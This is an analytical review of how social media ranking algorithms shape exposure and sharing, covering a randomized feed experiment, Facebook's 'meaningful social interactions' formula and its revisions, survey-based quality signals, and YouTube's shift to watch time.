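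The survey found no difference in political attitudes between treated and untreated users, and Kalra could rule out gaps as small as 5 percentage points. But the reported questions were about a wealth tax, redistribution and affirmative action, while most of the toxic political posts targeted Muslims. A person's views of Muslims could change without affecting their opinion of a wealth tax. Kalra also collected mental health data at the end of the experiment but left the analysis for later work, so the 2025 paper cannot show whether people were happier when they used TipTop less.

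### The cost in advertising

Kalra estimates that TipTop would lose about INR 4 million (US$48,000) in advertising revenue in the first month if it gave everyone random posts. Kalra calculates this by multiplying 35 fewer posts per user by 200 million users and by the platform's price of INR 0.55 per thousand advertising impressions.

The amount is small because advertising on TipTop is cheap. It is a 14% loss, and could be closer to 35% if revenue depends on time spent instead of posts viewed. The calculation assumes that all 200 million users behave like the active Hindi-language users in the sample, which probably makes the rupee figure too high.

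Kalra also reports that users viewed 2.5 fewer toxic posts for every rupee TipTop lost, which cannot be right at this price. TipTop lost about INR 0.02 per user from the drop in posts viewed, and each user saw five fewer toxic posts, so the figure should be about 250 per rupee.

### How much exposure changes sharing

To separate the influence of the feed from people's own tastes, Kalra built a model in which each user's sharing is a compromise between the two:

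toxic fraction of posts shared = (toxic fraction of feed)^θ × (user's own taste for toxic posts)^(1 − θ)

θ is 0 if the feed has no influence on the mix of posts a person shares, and 1 if the mix copies the feed. Random delivery gave all treated users a similar level of toxicity, so exposure to toxic posts fell most for those whose feeds had been most toxic. Kalra estimated θ from how much more these users' sharing changed than that of other treated users.

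The result was 0.16, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.04 to 0.27. Cutting the toxic fraction of the feed by 1% reduces the toxic fraction of what people share by about 0.16%, and halving it reduces the toxic fraction of what they share by only about 10%. The number of toxic posts shared fell by much more in the experiment, because people also viewed and shared fewer posts of every kind. In the model, this lower use accounts for about 55% of the fall.

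Kalra then simulated feeds that mix random posts with personally recommended ones. When 60% of the feed is random, heavy viewers share fewer toxic posts mainly because toxic posts make up less of what they share. At 80% or more, they share fewer mainly because they use the platform less. A partly random feed might therefore reduce the spread of toxic posts without driving many people away.

The 60% mix is appealing because the model assumes that the loss in viewing grows with the square of the gap between the feed and the user's taste, measured in logarithms, so small gaps reduce viewing very little. For example, if the average feed is 7.4% toxic and a user prefers one that is 10.8% toxic, making 60% of that user's feed random lowers its toxicity to 8.8%. By Kalra's formulas, this achieves 55% of the change in sharing that a fully random feed would, with only 31% of the loss in viewing.

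No one on TipTop received such a mix, and one of the experiment's results counts against the model. For the middle fifth of users, random delivery only lowered the toxic share of the feed from 7.0% to 6.7%, so the model predicts almost no drop in viewing. But these users viewed 17% fewer posts, presumably because they lost the jokes, film clips or devotional posts they liked, which the model doesn't account for. A 60% mix could therefore drive away more people than the simulation suggests.

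If a feed really mixed random and personalized posts, the algorithm could also learn from how users responded to the random ones. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) point out in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* that evaluations usually treat a change to a feed as a one-off event, although the recommender adapts to how users respond. Kalra's fully random feed prevented this adaptation by drawing new weights every day. In a mixed feed, a user who shared a hateful post from the random part could receive more like it in the personalized part.

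### Whether tastes are fixed

Kalra concludes that people's online behaviour mostly follows their existing tastes, so a different feed can do little to change it. The experiment shows that sharing habits can persist through a month of very different content. It is weaker evidence that tastes are fixed, because the model estimates each person's taste from what they shared before the experiment, when their feed was already personalized. If that feed had helped form their habits, the estimate would include its influence as part of their own taste.

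Researchers at Facebook (2021) found that a recommender can amplify the preferences of some users. When they tried to reduce those users' exposure to problematic content, exposure fell and overall engagement rose by 2%, so the trade-off on TipTop is not inevitable. Recommendations can also change what people choose without changing their tastes, by making them aware of what exists. *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (2022), a field experiment on the film site MovieLens, found that recommending a film raised the chance that someone would watch it by about 1.2 percentage points, from a base of less than 2%.

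A month may also be too short to show the full effects. In the X trial, seven weeks of a ranked feed shifted political opinions, but mainly through newly followed accounts, and people hardly use TipTop that way. The loss in use could also change over time. *The Economics of Algorithmic Personalization* (Agrawal, Athey and colleagues, 2026) found that personalization raised use of an Indian learning app by 14% in a trial and by more over five months of wider deployment, but the gains were concentrated in each user's first weeks. Removing personalization might therefore do the most damage to a platform's ability to keep new users, and TipTop's experiment excluded anyone who joined after it began.

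Only 1% of users received random posts, so creators had no reason to change what they made. If every user received them, creators could no longer gain a larger audience on TipTop by provoking people, and might make fewer hateful posts. That would reduce toxic exposure by more than 27%. But every post would have the same chance of being shown, so the best strategy would be to publish as many as possible. Spam could fill the feed even faster than it fills a chronological one, where users can unfollow spam accounts.

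### Shopping and streaming without personalization

Experiments in online shopping have found even larger losses. In *The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce*, Tianshu Sun and colleagues studied 555,800 customers of Alibaba, the Chinese shopping platform. Half of them had a home page that recommended products without using personal data. According to CKGSB, the business school where Sun teaches, clicks fell by 75%, page views by 34% and the value of sales by 81%. Customers could still search for products, so the fall in sales probably applies only to purchases made through the home page.

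Page views fell about as much as time spent on TipTop did, but sales fell far more. People may watch a video that only mildly interests them, but they are unlikely to buy a kettle they don't need.

Without personal data, Alibaba recommended about 280,000 different products, down from 4 million. Small and specialized merchants lost the most, while large, well-known ones lost little, according to USC's Marshall School of Business. Browsing and buying fell most among women, newer users and people in smaller cities and towns.

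Personalization can narrow what each person sees while widening what a platform shows overall. If one customer sees only fishing gear and another only cookbooks, each sees little variety, but both kinds of merchant find buyers. A home page of bestsellers might show neither fishing gear nor cookbooks. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes a similar result at Wayfair, an online furniture shop, which gave 95% of customers personal recommendations and showed the other 5% popular products. Personalization increased the overall variety of searches and sales. The survey reports that personal recommendations also increased the overall variety of podcasts people streamed in a Spotify field experiment, described in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* by Holtz et al. But some other recommenders in the survey led customers to the same products and made overall sales less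 varied.

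## Facebook's shift to comments and shares, and its retreat on politics and health

In January 2018 Facebook redirected its ranking optimizer, rather than weakening it as the chronological and random feeds did. The new target, which the company called "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), was meant to show people posts they would discuss with friends and family. In company tests the change mostly raised the number of daily users, but publishers and political parties told Facebook that the new ranking rewarded angrier posts and that they felt pressure to supply them. From 2020 Facebook removed some of the new signals from its ranking of health and political posts, and from 2021 until January 2025 its policy was to show people less politics.

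### Why Facebook changed its target

Facebook users commented, liked and reshared less and less through 2017. They had also been writing fewer posts of their own for years, and nothing the company tried had stopped the decline. Hagey and Horwitz's *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* describes leaked memos showing that people inside the company feared users might eventually stop using Facebook. The teams that studied the problem never established its cause, though they came to suspect that video and other professional content was partly to blame.

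Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, gave a different reason in public. He cited research suggesting that passively watching video was worse for people's well-being than interacting with others, and predicted that time spent on Facebook and some measures of engagement would fall. The two reasons were compatible. An employee said in an internal training video that the company had an ethical duty not to turn users into zombies, and that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them.

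### What each interaction was worth

Staff had little more than a month to choose the weights. Metz reports in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* that staff surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. They also examined experiments in which some posts had received extra likes or comments, and estimated how many more posts people wrote as a result. The weights therefore reflected both how much people valued a response and how much it encouraged them to keep posting.

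| Interaction | Points in early 2018 |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| RSVP to an event | 15 or 30 (accounts differ) |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment was "significant" if it had at least five different words or symbols. Messages and reshares also qualified if they included a photo or video. Metz reports that RSVPs were worth 15 points, while Hagey and Horwitz report 30.

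Facebook then multiplied the points by a number based on how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. This reflected the survey, in which people cared more about whom they interacted with than about how. If friends counted in full, a significant comment was worth 30 points from a friend, 15 from a fellow group member and 9 from a stranger, which was still nine times as much as a friend's like.

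The points didn't depend on what people said to each other, so a message of condolence and an insult of the same length both earned 30 points. Jenna Burrell, research director at the nonprofit Data & Society, told Metz that the internal document didn't mention any survey questions about the content of posts or comments.

Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" (MSI) metric treated posts from news outlets and politicians separately, because their readers are not their friends. According to an internal document quoted in *Ranking for engagement*, by Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, MSI gave no value to a user's like on a New York Times post. The post could earn points if the system predicted that the user would reshare it and that the user's friends would then comment, react or reshare it again. Facebook called these responses from friends "downstream MSI".

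A hypothetical example shows how this affected public posts. Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking a newspaper's gardening video but would never reshare it, and a 1% chance of resharing its story about a political dispute. If each reshare draws an average of four significant comments from friends, at 30 points each, the political story scores 0.01 × 4 × 30 = 1.2 points. The gardening video scores zero, although the user is ten times as likely to like it as to reshare the political story.

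### Effects on use and revenue

Three weeks after announcing MSI, Facebook told investors that people were spending about 50 million fewer hours a day on the site, a fall of roughly 5%. That is about two minutes for each of its 1.4 billion daily users. *People Spend Less Time on Facebook After News Feed Changes* (Huddleston, 2018) attributes the fall to the new ranking. This is doubtful because Facebook reported the figure with its results for the last quarter of 2017, which ended before it announced MSI on 11 January 2018. Earlier changes to the feed may explain most of the fall.

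The other figures in those results also cover the period before MSI. Quarterly revenue rose 47% from a year earlier to $12.97 billion. Daily users in the US and Canada fell for the first time, from 185 million to 184 million.

Facebook's internal tests are better evidence. Hagey and Horwitz report that in tests from August 2018, MSI reduced time on the platform, slowed the fall in comments and mostly raised the number of daily users. Metz describes a company research note from November 2019 that also lists gains in daily users and revenue, but reports that people spent more time looking at their News Feeds. Both could be right if people spent less time in other parts of Facebook. Neither account gives the size of the gains, so the tests show the direction of the effect on revenue but not whether it mattered much.

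The gains did not appear in every country, and they did not last. In April 2018 Facebook found that relying on MSI was reducing its daily Android users in India, and by the end of September it was using a mixture of MSI and recommended video in 11 countries. Facebook had chosen MSI partly as a proxy for retention, and this worked for about a year. In early 2019 the ranking team concluded that optimizing for MSI no longer increased the number of sessions.

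### Satisfaction and outrage

Zuckerberg had said that time on Facebook would become more valuable, but in repeated surveys by company data scientists in the summer of 2018, many users said the quality of their feeds had fallen. According to a memo that Hagey and Horwitz cite, MSI had one clear benefit, which was that posts from close connections were more trustworthy and more meaningful to users than posts from distant acquaintances. But Hagey and Horwitz conclude that the harm from the weight on comments and reshares outweighed this benefit.

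An effect on well-being would be harder to detect. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that ranking changes can alter how often people report particular experiences, such as harassment, but seldom shift satisfaction or well-being enough for a typical experiment to detect. Suppose a platform asks 100,000 people whether they are satisfied with their lives, half of them on the new ranking and half on the old, and about 50% say yes. The survey would often miss a difference between the two groups of less than 0.9 percentage points. Among almost three billion users, even a smaller difference could affect millions of people.

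MSI contained no term for anger, but arguments produce a lot of long comments, so a post that started an argument could score very highly. In November 2018 a company researcher found that posts linking to BuzzFeed, an online publisher, got more clicks when they had more negative comments. The same was true for 13 other popular publishers and websites. In other memos, staff wrote that "misinformation, toxicity, and violent content are inordinately prevalent among reshares".

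### How publishers and parties adapted

Jonah Peretti, BuzzFeed's chief executive, wrote to Facebook in the autumn of 2018 to complain that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". One of BuzzFeed's most successful posts was a list of things that "almost all white people" are guilty of saying. It drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people criticizing the post or arguing about race. BuzzFeed's news videos and its articles on self-care and animals reached few people.

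BuzzFeed had an interest in criticizing MSI, because its traffic had fallen 13% between the second half of 2017 and the first half of 2018. Other publishers lost more, with traffic falling 46% at Breitbart, a conservative news site, and 53% at Topix, which ran local forums. These losses help explain why publishers adapted so quickly, since a site that has lost half its visitors has a strong reason to post whatever still spreads.

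Political parties described the same pressure. A Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the new ranking. Spanish parties told Facebook's researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and some European parties said they had changed their policy positions to do better on the platform. Facebook heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* describes how US politicians similarly learned to be less civil because uncivil posts attracted more attention.

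Most of this evidence comes from the people who wrote the posts, and parties may prefer to blame an algorithm for their own negative campaigning. Independent figures from Spain are also inconclusive. Constella Intelligence, a digital security firm, found that insults and threats on public Facebook pages about Spanish politics and society rose 43% over 15 months. But the period began with the clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017, which would have made debate angrier under any ranking algorithm.

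Zaman, Couto and Garimella (2026), in *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook*, offer broader evidence that supply changed. They collected lists of the public pages and groups that 1,115 American users followed, sampled 10% of these pages and groups, and used a language model to classify about 187 million posts as political or non-political. They fitted a statistical model to the period before MSI, accounting for trends, seasons and overall activity, and projected it forward to estimate what would have happened without MSI.

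The political share of posts was 15.5% above the projection in the first year after the change and 22.1% above it over four years. The number of political posts hardly differed from the projection, so the share rose because there were fewer posts about other things. If politics would otherwise have made up 18% of posts, its average in the study, a 15.5% increase in its share implies about 16% fewer non-political posts.

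Zaman and colleagues conclude that the new ranking filtered non-political posts out of people's feeds, but their data cannot show this because they counted what pages and groups published, not what feeds displayed. The result fits better with owners of non-political pages posting less after losing much of their audience. The one-year estimate is more convincing than the four-year one because a projection from pre-2018 data cannot account for the pandemic.

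In *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, Clementson (2026) describes engagement ranking as a "selection environment". People who post learn which messages ranking rewards, and the supply of information gradually changes for everyone. Clementson argues that this explains how ranking can seriously damage public debate even when short experiments find mixed effects on opinions.

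The 2020 election study could not detect this kind of damage. By then, publishers and parties had spent more than two years learning what MSI rewarded, so users with chronological feeds were still reading posts written for the ranked feed.

### How extreme posts gain an advantage

Germano and colleagues built a model in which a higher weight on likes and shares favours extreme posts, even though the ranking uses no information about politics. People in the model read news items about a disputed fact, such as the benefit of a vaccine. An item gains 1 point of popularity when someone clicks on it, and η more points if that person also likes or shares it. Popular items appear higher in the ranking, where they get more clicks.

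The result depends on who likes and shares. In the model, people respond only to items close to their own view, and those with more extreme views respond more often. In its simplest version, the formula is:

chance of liking or sharing a suitable item = 1 − e^(−z²/2)

Here z is the distance of the person's view from the centre, in standard deviations. Someone half a standard deviation from the centre responds to 12% of suitable items, and someone two standard deviations away responds to 86%. A click from either person adds 1 point if η is 0. If η is 10, a click on a suitable item adds an average of 2.2 points from the moderate reader and 9.6 from the extreme one. Extreme items therefore rise in the ranking, and moderate readers see more of them. Engagement goes up, but the items people read are on average further from the truth.

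The conclusion changes if people with moderate and extreme views are equally likely to respond, as they might be with restaurant reviews. A higher weight on likes and shares can then make the ranking more accurate, because it pools what many people know. The model therefore supports weighting them differently by topic, roughly as Facebook later did.

To see whether MSI had the predicted effect, Germano and colleagues compared surveys from before and after January 2018. In Italy, the share of people with non-moderate political views rose by about 5 percentage points more among those who used the internet to form political opinions than among those who didn't, from a base of 36%. In the United States, the share who called themselves very liberal or very conservative rose by 4 to 7 points more among Facebook users than among users of other social media, from a base of 19%.

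Dislike of opposing parties also grew more among the Italian internet users, by about 0.12 standard deviations according to the article's table. (Its text gives 0.9, apparently by mistake.)

These effects are large for a change in ranking, and there are reasons to be cautious about them. The Italian survey asked about the internet in general, not Facebook. Italy also had an election in early 2018. Excluding the months before it made the estimates somewhat larger, but the remaining data could still reflect the election's aftermath. The American data come from only six surveys over three and a half years, too few to show whether Facebook users were already following a different trend.

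Guess and colleagues found no comparable effect in 2020. Germano and colleagues plausibly attribute this to the 2020 study's short length and the small share of users it covered. The surveys are consistent with the model, but they don't give a reliable estimate of how much polarization MSI caused, because people who use Facebook differ from those who don't, and other events in 2018 may have affected the two groups differently.

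A redirected ranking algorithm can optimize for a flawed measure more effectively than a weakened one, as Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" (MSI) formula shows. A chronological feed gives an argument no special advantage over a holiday photo. Under MSI, Facebook used its full ability to predict behaviour to find posts that would generate long comments and chains of reshares, and showed them to the people most likely to continue the chain. For posts between close friends, MSI may have been a better goal than clicks or viewing time. For public posts, it was a poor measure of meaningful interaction, and better predictions of comments would have made the problem worse.

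### Removing the weight on anger

Facebook revised the formula several times. At first every reaction emoji was worth 5 points, so "angry" counted five times as much as a like. The company later cut "angry" to 1.5 points, and then planned to reduce it to zero around 1 October 2020. A document from July 2020 shows that staff considered 0 and 0.5, and asked the communications team which would be easier to defend in public. Metz reports no measurement of the effect on people's feeds.

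Giving the angry emoji a weight of zero stops the optimizer from favouring posts because they attract it, but leaves the other rewards for anger in place. On the 2018 scale, a furious comment from a friend would still earn a post 30 points. The change also affects posts that deserve an angry response. People may use the emoji to attack a politician or to support someone describing mistreatment at work, and neither use would count.

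The meaning of a reaction also varies between countries. One employee wrote in 2019 that people in Myanmar considered a "haha" on a serious post insulting. At the time, the formula gave it the same weight as a heart. The revision planned for October 2020 tried to correct for other misleading signals, for example by excluding deleted and single-character comments. These changes made the formula slightly more accurate, but it still did not measure whether a conversation was worth having.

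### Removing predicted comments and shares for politics and health

Some staff wanted to stop rewarding the spread of posts through long chains of reshares. In April 2019 a data scientist proposed limiting "deep reshares", posts that reach someone who is neither a friend nor a follower of the original author. Researchers later focused on downstream MSI, the part of the ranking formula that raised a post's score if people further along the chain were likely to comment on or share it.

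Early tests showed that reducing this term for civic and health posts curbed the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change for both topics in spring 2020. Hagey and Horwitz don't report by how much the spread fell. These topics were a sensible place to start, because participants from several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that the negative relationship between quality and engagement is stronger for political and health content. For example, half of the Facebook posts about the 2016 US election with the most engagement were misinformation. Two other platforms at the workshop also used modified ranking for civic and health posts.

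Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, proposed in April 2020 to extend the change to other content. She wrote in a memo about the meeting that Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea, but "we wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". Facebook had adopted MSI as a proxy for what was good for its users and its business, and was now using MSI to decide whether to correct MSI's own faults. A correction that worked by reducing comments and reshares would almost inevitably look like a failure by that measure.

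Facebook introduced emergency measures around the November 2020 election, but its broader and more lasting change to political ranking began in 2021. In February it started testing ways to show people less political content, and in August it expanded tests that put less emphasis on how likely someone was to comment on or share a political post. In a statement that Cunningham and colleagues quote, Facebook later said it had stopped using these predictions to raise the rank of civic posts.

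Facebook had now decided that a prediction of more comments or shares was not a good enough reason to show someone a political post. This differed from the angry-emoji cut because Facebook was no longer trying to tell good comments from bad ones. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that the disadvantages of engagement-based measures outweighed the benefits for sensitive topics such as politics.

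Users may have welcomed the change, which user surveys had helped to prompt. A 2022 experiment on Twitter found a similar preference. When people rated whether they wanted to see more tweets like those in their ranked timelines, their answers were 0.18 standard deviations lower for political tweets. This is only indirect evidence about satisfaction with Facebook, and people who want fewer political posts in general may still miss the ones that kept them informed.

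### How much less news people saw

Facebook made other changes besides removing predicted comments and shares from its ranking formula. It extended the reduction in political content to more users in 2022 and applied it worldwide that July. In April 2023 it also began to prevent several political posts from appearing in a row. Outside researchers can therefore estimate the effect of the whole policy, but not the separate effect of removing the two predictions.

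*Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (Talaga, Wertz and colleagues, 2025) is based on 5.2 million posts from 40 American news organizations. Between 2021 and 2024, the average number of reactions to a news post fell by 78%. The organizations did not post less, so a lack of material cannot explain the fall.

To estimate what would have happened without the policy, the study used 396,468 posts from 21 pages that had nothing to do with news, such as those of Walmart, Netflix and the National Football League. Reactions to news and non-news posts had followed fairly similar trends before 2021. The method assumes that they would have continued to do so, and divides the change in reactions to news by the change in reactions to other posts:

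effect of the policy = (news reactions after ÷ before) / (non-news reactions after ÷ before)

Reactions to the non-news pages rose by 78% over the same period. For the two overall figures, the formula gives 0.22 / 1.78 = 0.12, so news posts received 88% fewer reactions than they would have if they had followed the non-news trend.

That comparison probably exaggerates the effect. When Facebook moves a news post down the feed, another post takes its place, and some of those replacements may have come from pages like Netflix's. If so, the policy itself raised reactions to the non-news pages, so they can't show what would have happened without it. The pages also belong to large brands, whose popularity may have changed for other reasons. The unadjusted 78% fall doesn't depend on these pages, but it includes any general loss of interest in news.

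Reactions are also an imperfect measure of views. If Facebook stopped favouring posts that provoke a response, reactions could fall even if just as many people saw the news. *Platforms as Editors* (Shen, 2025) used Facebook's own view counts to examine a shorter period around 19 July 2022, when the company announced a reduction in political content. Average views per news post fell by about 27%, from 100,000 in the three weeks before the announcement to 73,000 in the three weeks after. The rate at which viewers commented or shared didn't change significantly, which supports using engagement as a rough guide to views.

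Zaman and colleagues found that the 2021 policy reduced the volume of political posts by only 0.4 to 0.6% and left their share of all posts unchanged. They concluded that it probably had a negligible effect on how much politics people saw. These findings seem to contradict the results above because the studies measured different things.

| Study | What it measured | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
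| Talaga and colleagues | Reactions per post from 40 news organizations | Earlier levels, and 21 non-news pages | −78% between 2021 and 2024 |
| Shen | Views per news post | The three weeks before the July 2022 announcement | −27% |
| Zaman and colleagues | Political posts published by pages and groups that users followed | Projection from earlier trends | −0.4 to −0.6% |

The three results are consistent if pages kept publishing political posts but Facebook showed them to far fewer people, since a count of published posts would hardly change even if nobody saw them. None of the studies could observe everything in individual users' feeds, which would be the best way to measure exposure.

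The policy appears to have reduced the visibility of both unreliable and reliable sources. From 2016 to early 2025, low-quality outlets averaged 2,924 reactions per post, compared with 915 for high-quality outlets. While the policy was in force, reactions to both fell to similarly low levels. That would fit with low-quality outlets having gained the most from ranking that rewarded comments and shares, although Facebook was also demoting misinformation directly. Reactions by outlet don't show how many false posts people saw, and readers who lose access to accurate reporting may end up no better informed.

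### How newsrooms responded

Publishers had adapted to MSI in 2018, and Shen tested whether they adapted again when Facebook reduced the reward for political content. Newspapers often give the same article different headlines in print and online, so the print headline shows how editors present a story when they are not writing for a feed. One 2017 New York Times article, for example, had the phrase "repeal the Affordable Care Act" in its online headline and "dismantling the Care Act" in its print headline. Shen scored each headline by whether its phrases were more typical of Democrats or Republicans in Congress.

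Before the July 2022 announcement, the gap in slant between the online and print versions of a headline was larger for more political articles, growing by 0.71 points for each point of slant in the print headline. In the three weeks after the announcement, that figure fell to 0.41, a drop of about 43%. Over a four-week window, the drop was about 31%. The headlines' emotional tone and the number of posts per day didn't change. Shen repeated the test on randomly chosen dates without an announcement and found no significant effect.

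Editors seem to have put less effort into rewriting political headlines for an audience that Facebook was about to reduce. After the announcement, online headlines reflected the slant of the print versions more closely. This didn't necessarily make them neutral, since an article with a strongly partisan print headline was more likely to have a partisan one online too.

Shen also modeled how readers, newspapers and Facebook's ranking respond to one another, and estimated that the ranking nearly tripled the reward for political slant compared with readers' own preferences. In a simulation, changing the algorithm eliminated about 90% of the slant that newspapers add online, a much larger change than the one observed after the real announcement. A few weeks may be too short for newsrooms to change their habits completely, but the model may also overstate the algorithm's influence on decisions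 that editors make for other reasons.

The timing is still informative. Newspapers adjusted within weeks, a response that an experiment on a small share of users would have missed.

### The reversal in January 2025

On 7 January 2025 Meta, Facebook's parent company, announced that it would stop demoting news and civic content and relaxed its moderation rules. Talaga and colleagues found that average reactions per news post rose from 633 to 1,193 (88%), which was still half the average of 2,397 between April 2020 and March 2021. Reactions rose for low- and medium-quality outlets but not for high-quality ones.

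The rise supports the view that Facebook's policy caused much of the earlier fall, rather than a lasting loss of interest in news. But the data end on 13 February 2025, only five weeks after the announcement, and the rise is estimated to have started on 9 December 2024, before the announcement. The margin of error, from 11 November to 12 January, includes both the announcement and the weeks just after a presidential election.

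Politics could explain the pattern across outlets as well. Low-quality outlets received significantly more reactions than high-quality ones around earlier presidential elections, so their gains in early 2025 may partly reflect Donald Trump's return to office. Data from later in 2025, when interest in the new administration had settled, would help separate the two explanations.

Facebook could stop demoting political posts without restoring its 2018 ranking weights. Publishers would then regain some of their audience but get no special reward for starting arguments. If Facebook also restored the weight on predicted comments and shares, publishers would have the same reason to provoke people as before. Researchers could use Shen's method to tell which happened, because a renewed reward for slant should make online headlines diverge from their print versions again.

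## Adding quality and satisfaction to what is optimized

Facebook corrected its 2018 formula mostly by changing how much each kind of engagement counted. A platform can also redirect its ranking by keeping its engagement predictions and adding terms for other things, such as whether people say a video was worth watching or whether trained raters consider it reliable. Cunningham and colleagues consider better quality signals and wider use of surveys about individual items the most promising near-term ways to improve ranking. In the best-known cases, people used the platform less at first and more later, but there is little public evidence for the later increase.

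### From survey answers to a ranking term

Platforms that use item surveys in ranking ask a small random sample of users about individual items, then predict everyone else's answers from information such as viewing history, the item's topic and the predicted chance of a like. They add each prediction to the value function with its own weight. Five of the seven platforms at the 2024 workshop already used such surveys.

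YouTube asks viewers to rate a video from one to five stars. According to a 2021 company post, only time spent on videos that earn four or five stars counts as "valued watchtime". YouTube trains a model to predict these ratings and tests it on ratings kept out of the training data.

Random sampling gives surveys an advantage over likes and comments, most of which come from a small minority of users. But people can ignore a survey, and those who answer may differ from those who don't. Facebook Reels, a short-video feed, now ranks videos partly by users' predicted answers to the question "How well does this video match your interests?", according to PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model* (2026). Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) lists bias in how the company samples users and delivers the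 survey as a problem it still needs to work on.

The typical correlation of 0.2 between predicted and actual answers is low but still useful, because ranking selects from a large pool. Suppose predictions and answers are normally distributed and a platform shows only the 1% of posts with the highest predictions. The actual answers for those posts would average about 0.5 standard deviations above the mean, higher than roughly 70% of all posts. With a perfect predictor, the average would be 2.7 standard deviations above the mean.

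Predictions this rough also cluster around the average, with only about a fifth of the spread of real answers, so the platform has to give them a large weight before they change the order of the feed much. Several platforms found that the same model was more accurate for some users than others, and that its accuracy differed between topics such as cats and politics. They might need to collect extra answers where it does badly.

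### How the wording changes the answer

Workshop participants often got significantly different results when they asked "Does this post make you angry?" than when they asked whether it would make people angry. They saw similar gaps between asking whether someone likes a post and asking whether it is "good for the world". The answer scale matters too, because people rarely choose anything below 4 out of 5. Posts qualify as "worth your time" so easily that the question hardly separates somewhat worthwhile posts from very worthwhile ones. One YouTube survey dealt with this by offering mostly positive options, from "not good" up to "absolutely outstanding".

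This sensitivity gives companies a lot of discretion. Multiple platforms tried different wordings to find questions whose answers matched their existing quality scores. Former Facebook employees have said that the company chose "good for the world" because the answers tracked other measures of misinformation. A company can then use a harmless-sounding question to justify demoting posts it already wanted to demote.

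The answers can still be informative. Facebook found in 2020 that posts with very high reach, especially the top 1 or 2%, were rated "good for the world" less often than average and "bad for the world" more often. But a company's claim that its feed reflects what users want depends on which question it chose to ask.

### Ratings of the item itself

Satisfaction is also a poor guide to accuracy. YouTube conceded in its 2021 post that someone may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat. For news and information, it therefore adds ratings from human evaluators, who consider the speaker's reputation, the expertise the topic requires and whether the video delivers what it promises. YouTube trains a model to reproduce these judgments and applies it to every video. It then gives more promotion to videos that score higher for being authoritative.

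Other quality signals don't need raters. Facebook has used the amount of traffic a website gets from outside Facebook, reasoning that a site with few other visitors may owe its audience to Facebook's ranking. LinkedIn predicts whether a post shares "knowledge and advice".

Pinterest, where people collect images, uses surveys to estimate image quality. *Improving Quality of Recommended Content through Pinner Surveys*, thenote.app's summary of a Pinterest post, describes how the company asks users to rate images and trains a model on their ratings. The model takes in a list of numbers that describes each image's content and learns to predict which image in a pair users rated higher. It can then score the visual quality of images that nobody has rated.

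Bill Ready, Pinterest's chief executive, compares the content that engagement ranking favours to a car crash, which people can't look away from, though almost all would say no if asked whether they wanted to see another. Social Media Today reports that Pinterest also ranks on stated preferences, such as the skin tone or hair pattern a user wants to see first. Pinterest says that relying on these signals can hurt its metrics at first and will raise retention later, but the article gives no figures for either effect. Pinterest makes this argument in a guide that uses the same wording as the abstract by Cunningham and colleagues, two of whom are Pinterest employees, so the guide is not independent support.

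### YouTube's switch from clicks to watch time

In early 2011 YouTube's recommendations were designed to produce as many views as possible. Someone looking for footage of a fight might click on a picture of a punch, find a man in his living room talking about the fight, and try another video. The system counted each of these clicks as a success. On 15 March 2012 YouTube made watch time the deciding factor, and views fell by about 20% in one day, according to Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* (2015).

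Cunningham and colleagues cite this as a case where clicks fell at first but retention later rose. The 2021 YouTube post they cite confirms the fall in views but doesn't report a rise in retention. Cristos Goodrow, who ran YouTube's search and recommendations, told Business Insider that as many people visited the site as before and that they watched for longer.

Accounts from 2012 disagree even about whether total watch time rose. In a post that August, YouTube said that watch time had increased immediately. Softpedia's *The site is emphasizing time spent watching as opposed to clicks* reported that total time on the site had fallen along with views, although the average time per video had risen from 3.39 minutes in January to 3.95. That 17% rise would not offset a 20% fall in views, which would require a 25% rise. YouTube could measure its own traffic directly, which favours its version,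 but it was also defending the change to creators who had lost views.

Watch time grew after the 2012 switch. YouTube said in 2015 that it had been rising by 50% a year, and it reached a billion hours a day in the autumn of 2016. It is hard to say how much of this growth came from the switch. Wojcicki and Goodrow write in *Stretch*, a chapter of John Doerr's book *Measure What Matters*, that engineers found around 150 further small improvements in 2016 alone.

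Susan Wojcicki, who became YouTube's chief executive in 2014, also separates watch time into the number of daily viewers and the time each one spends. When she arrived, YouTube was doing well on time per viewer but had more room to grow in the number of viewers. This suggests that the time people spent watching had increased more than how often they came back. The 2012 change is good evidence that a platform can survive a large drop in clicks, but weak evidence about retention.

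Watch time is also a form of engagement, and it has its own errors. Goodrow used to ask colleagues which of two videos YouTube should show someone who searches for how to tie a bow tie. One teaches it in a minute, and the other is ten minutes of jokes that may not teach it at all. He chose the second, arguing that people who watch seven minutes of a video must be happier than people who watch one. That may be true of people with a free evening, but someone dressing for a wedding would probably prefer the one-minute lesson.

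YouTube later accepted part of this criticism. The 2021 post says that "not all watchtime is equal" and gives the example of staying up late watching random videos. Wojcicki and Goodrow say YouTube first used satisfaction in recommendations in 2015, while a spokeswoman quoted by Fortune (2019) said 2016. YouTube's current help page for creators lists satisfaction alongside whether people choose a video and how long they keep watching.

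The 2012 change applied to the whole site, so creators responded to it as well. One creator, whose videos Goodrow recalls as misleading, told him that he had quit his job to make them and could no longer pay his mortgage. Others made their videos shorter to raise the percentage that viewers finished, or longer to collect more minutes. YouTube replied that neither would necessarily work, because it was optimizing for the length of the whole viewing session.

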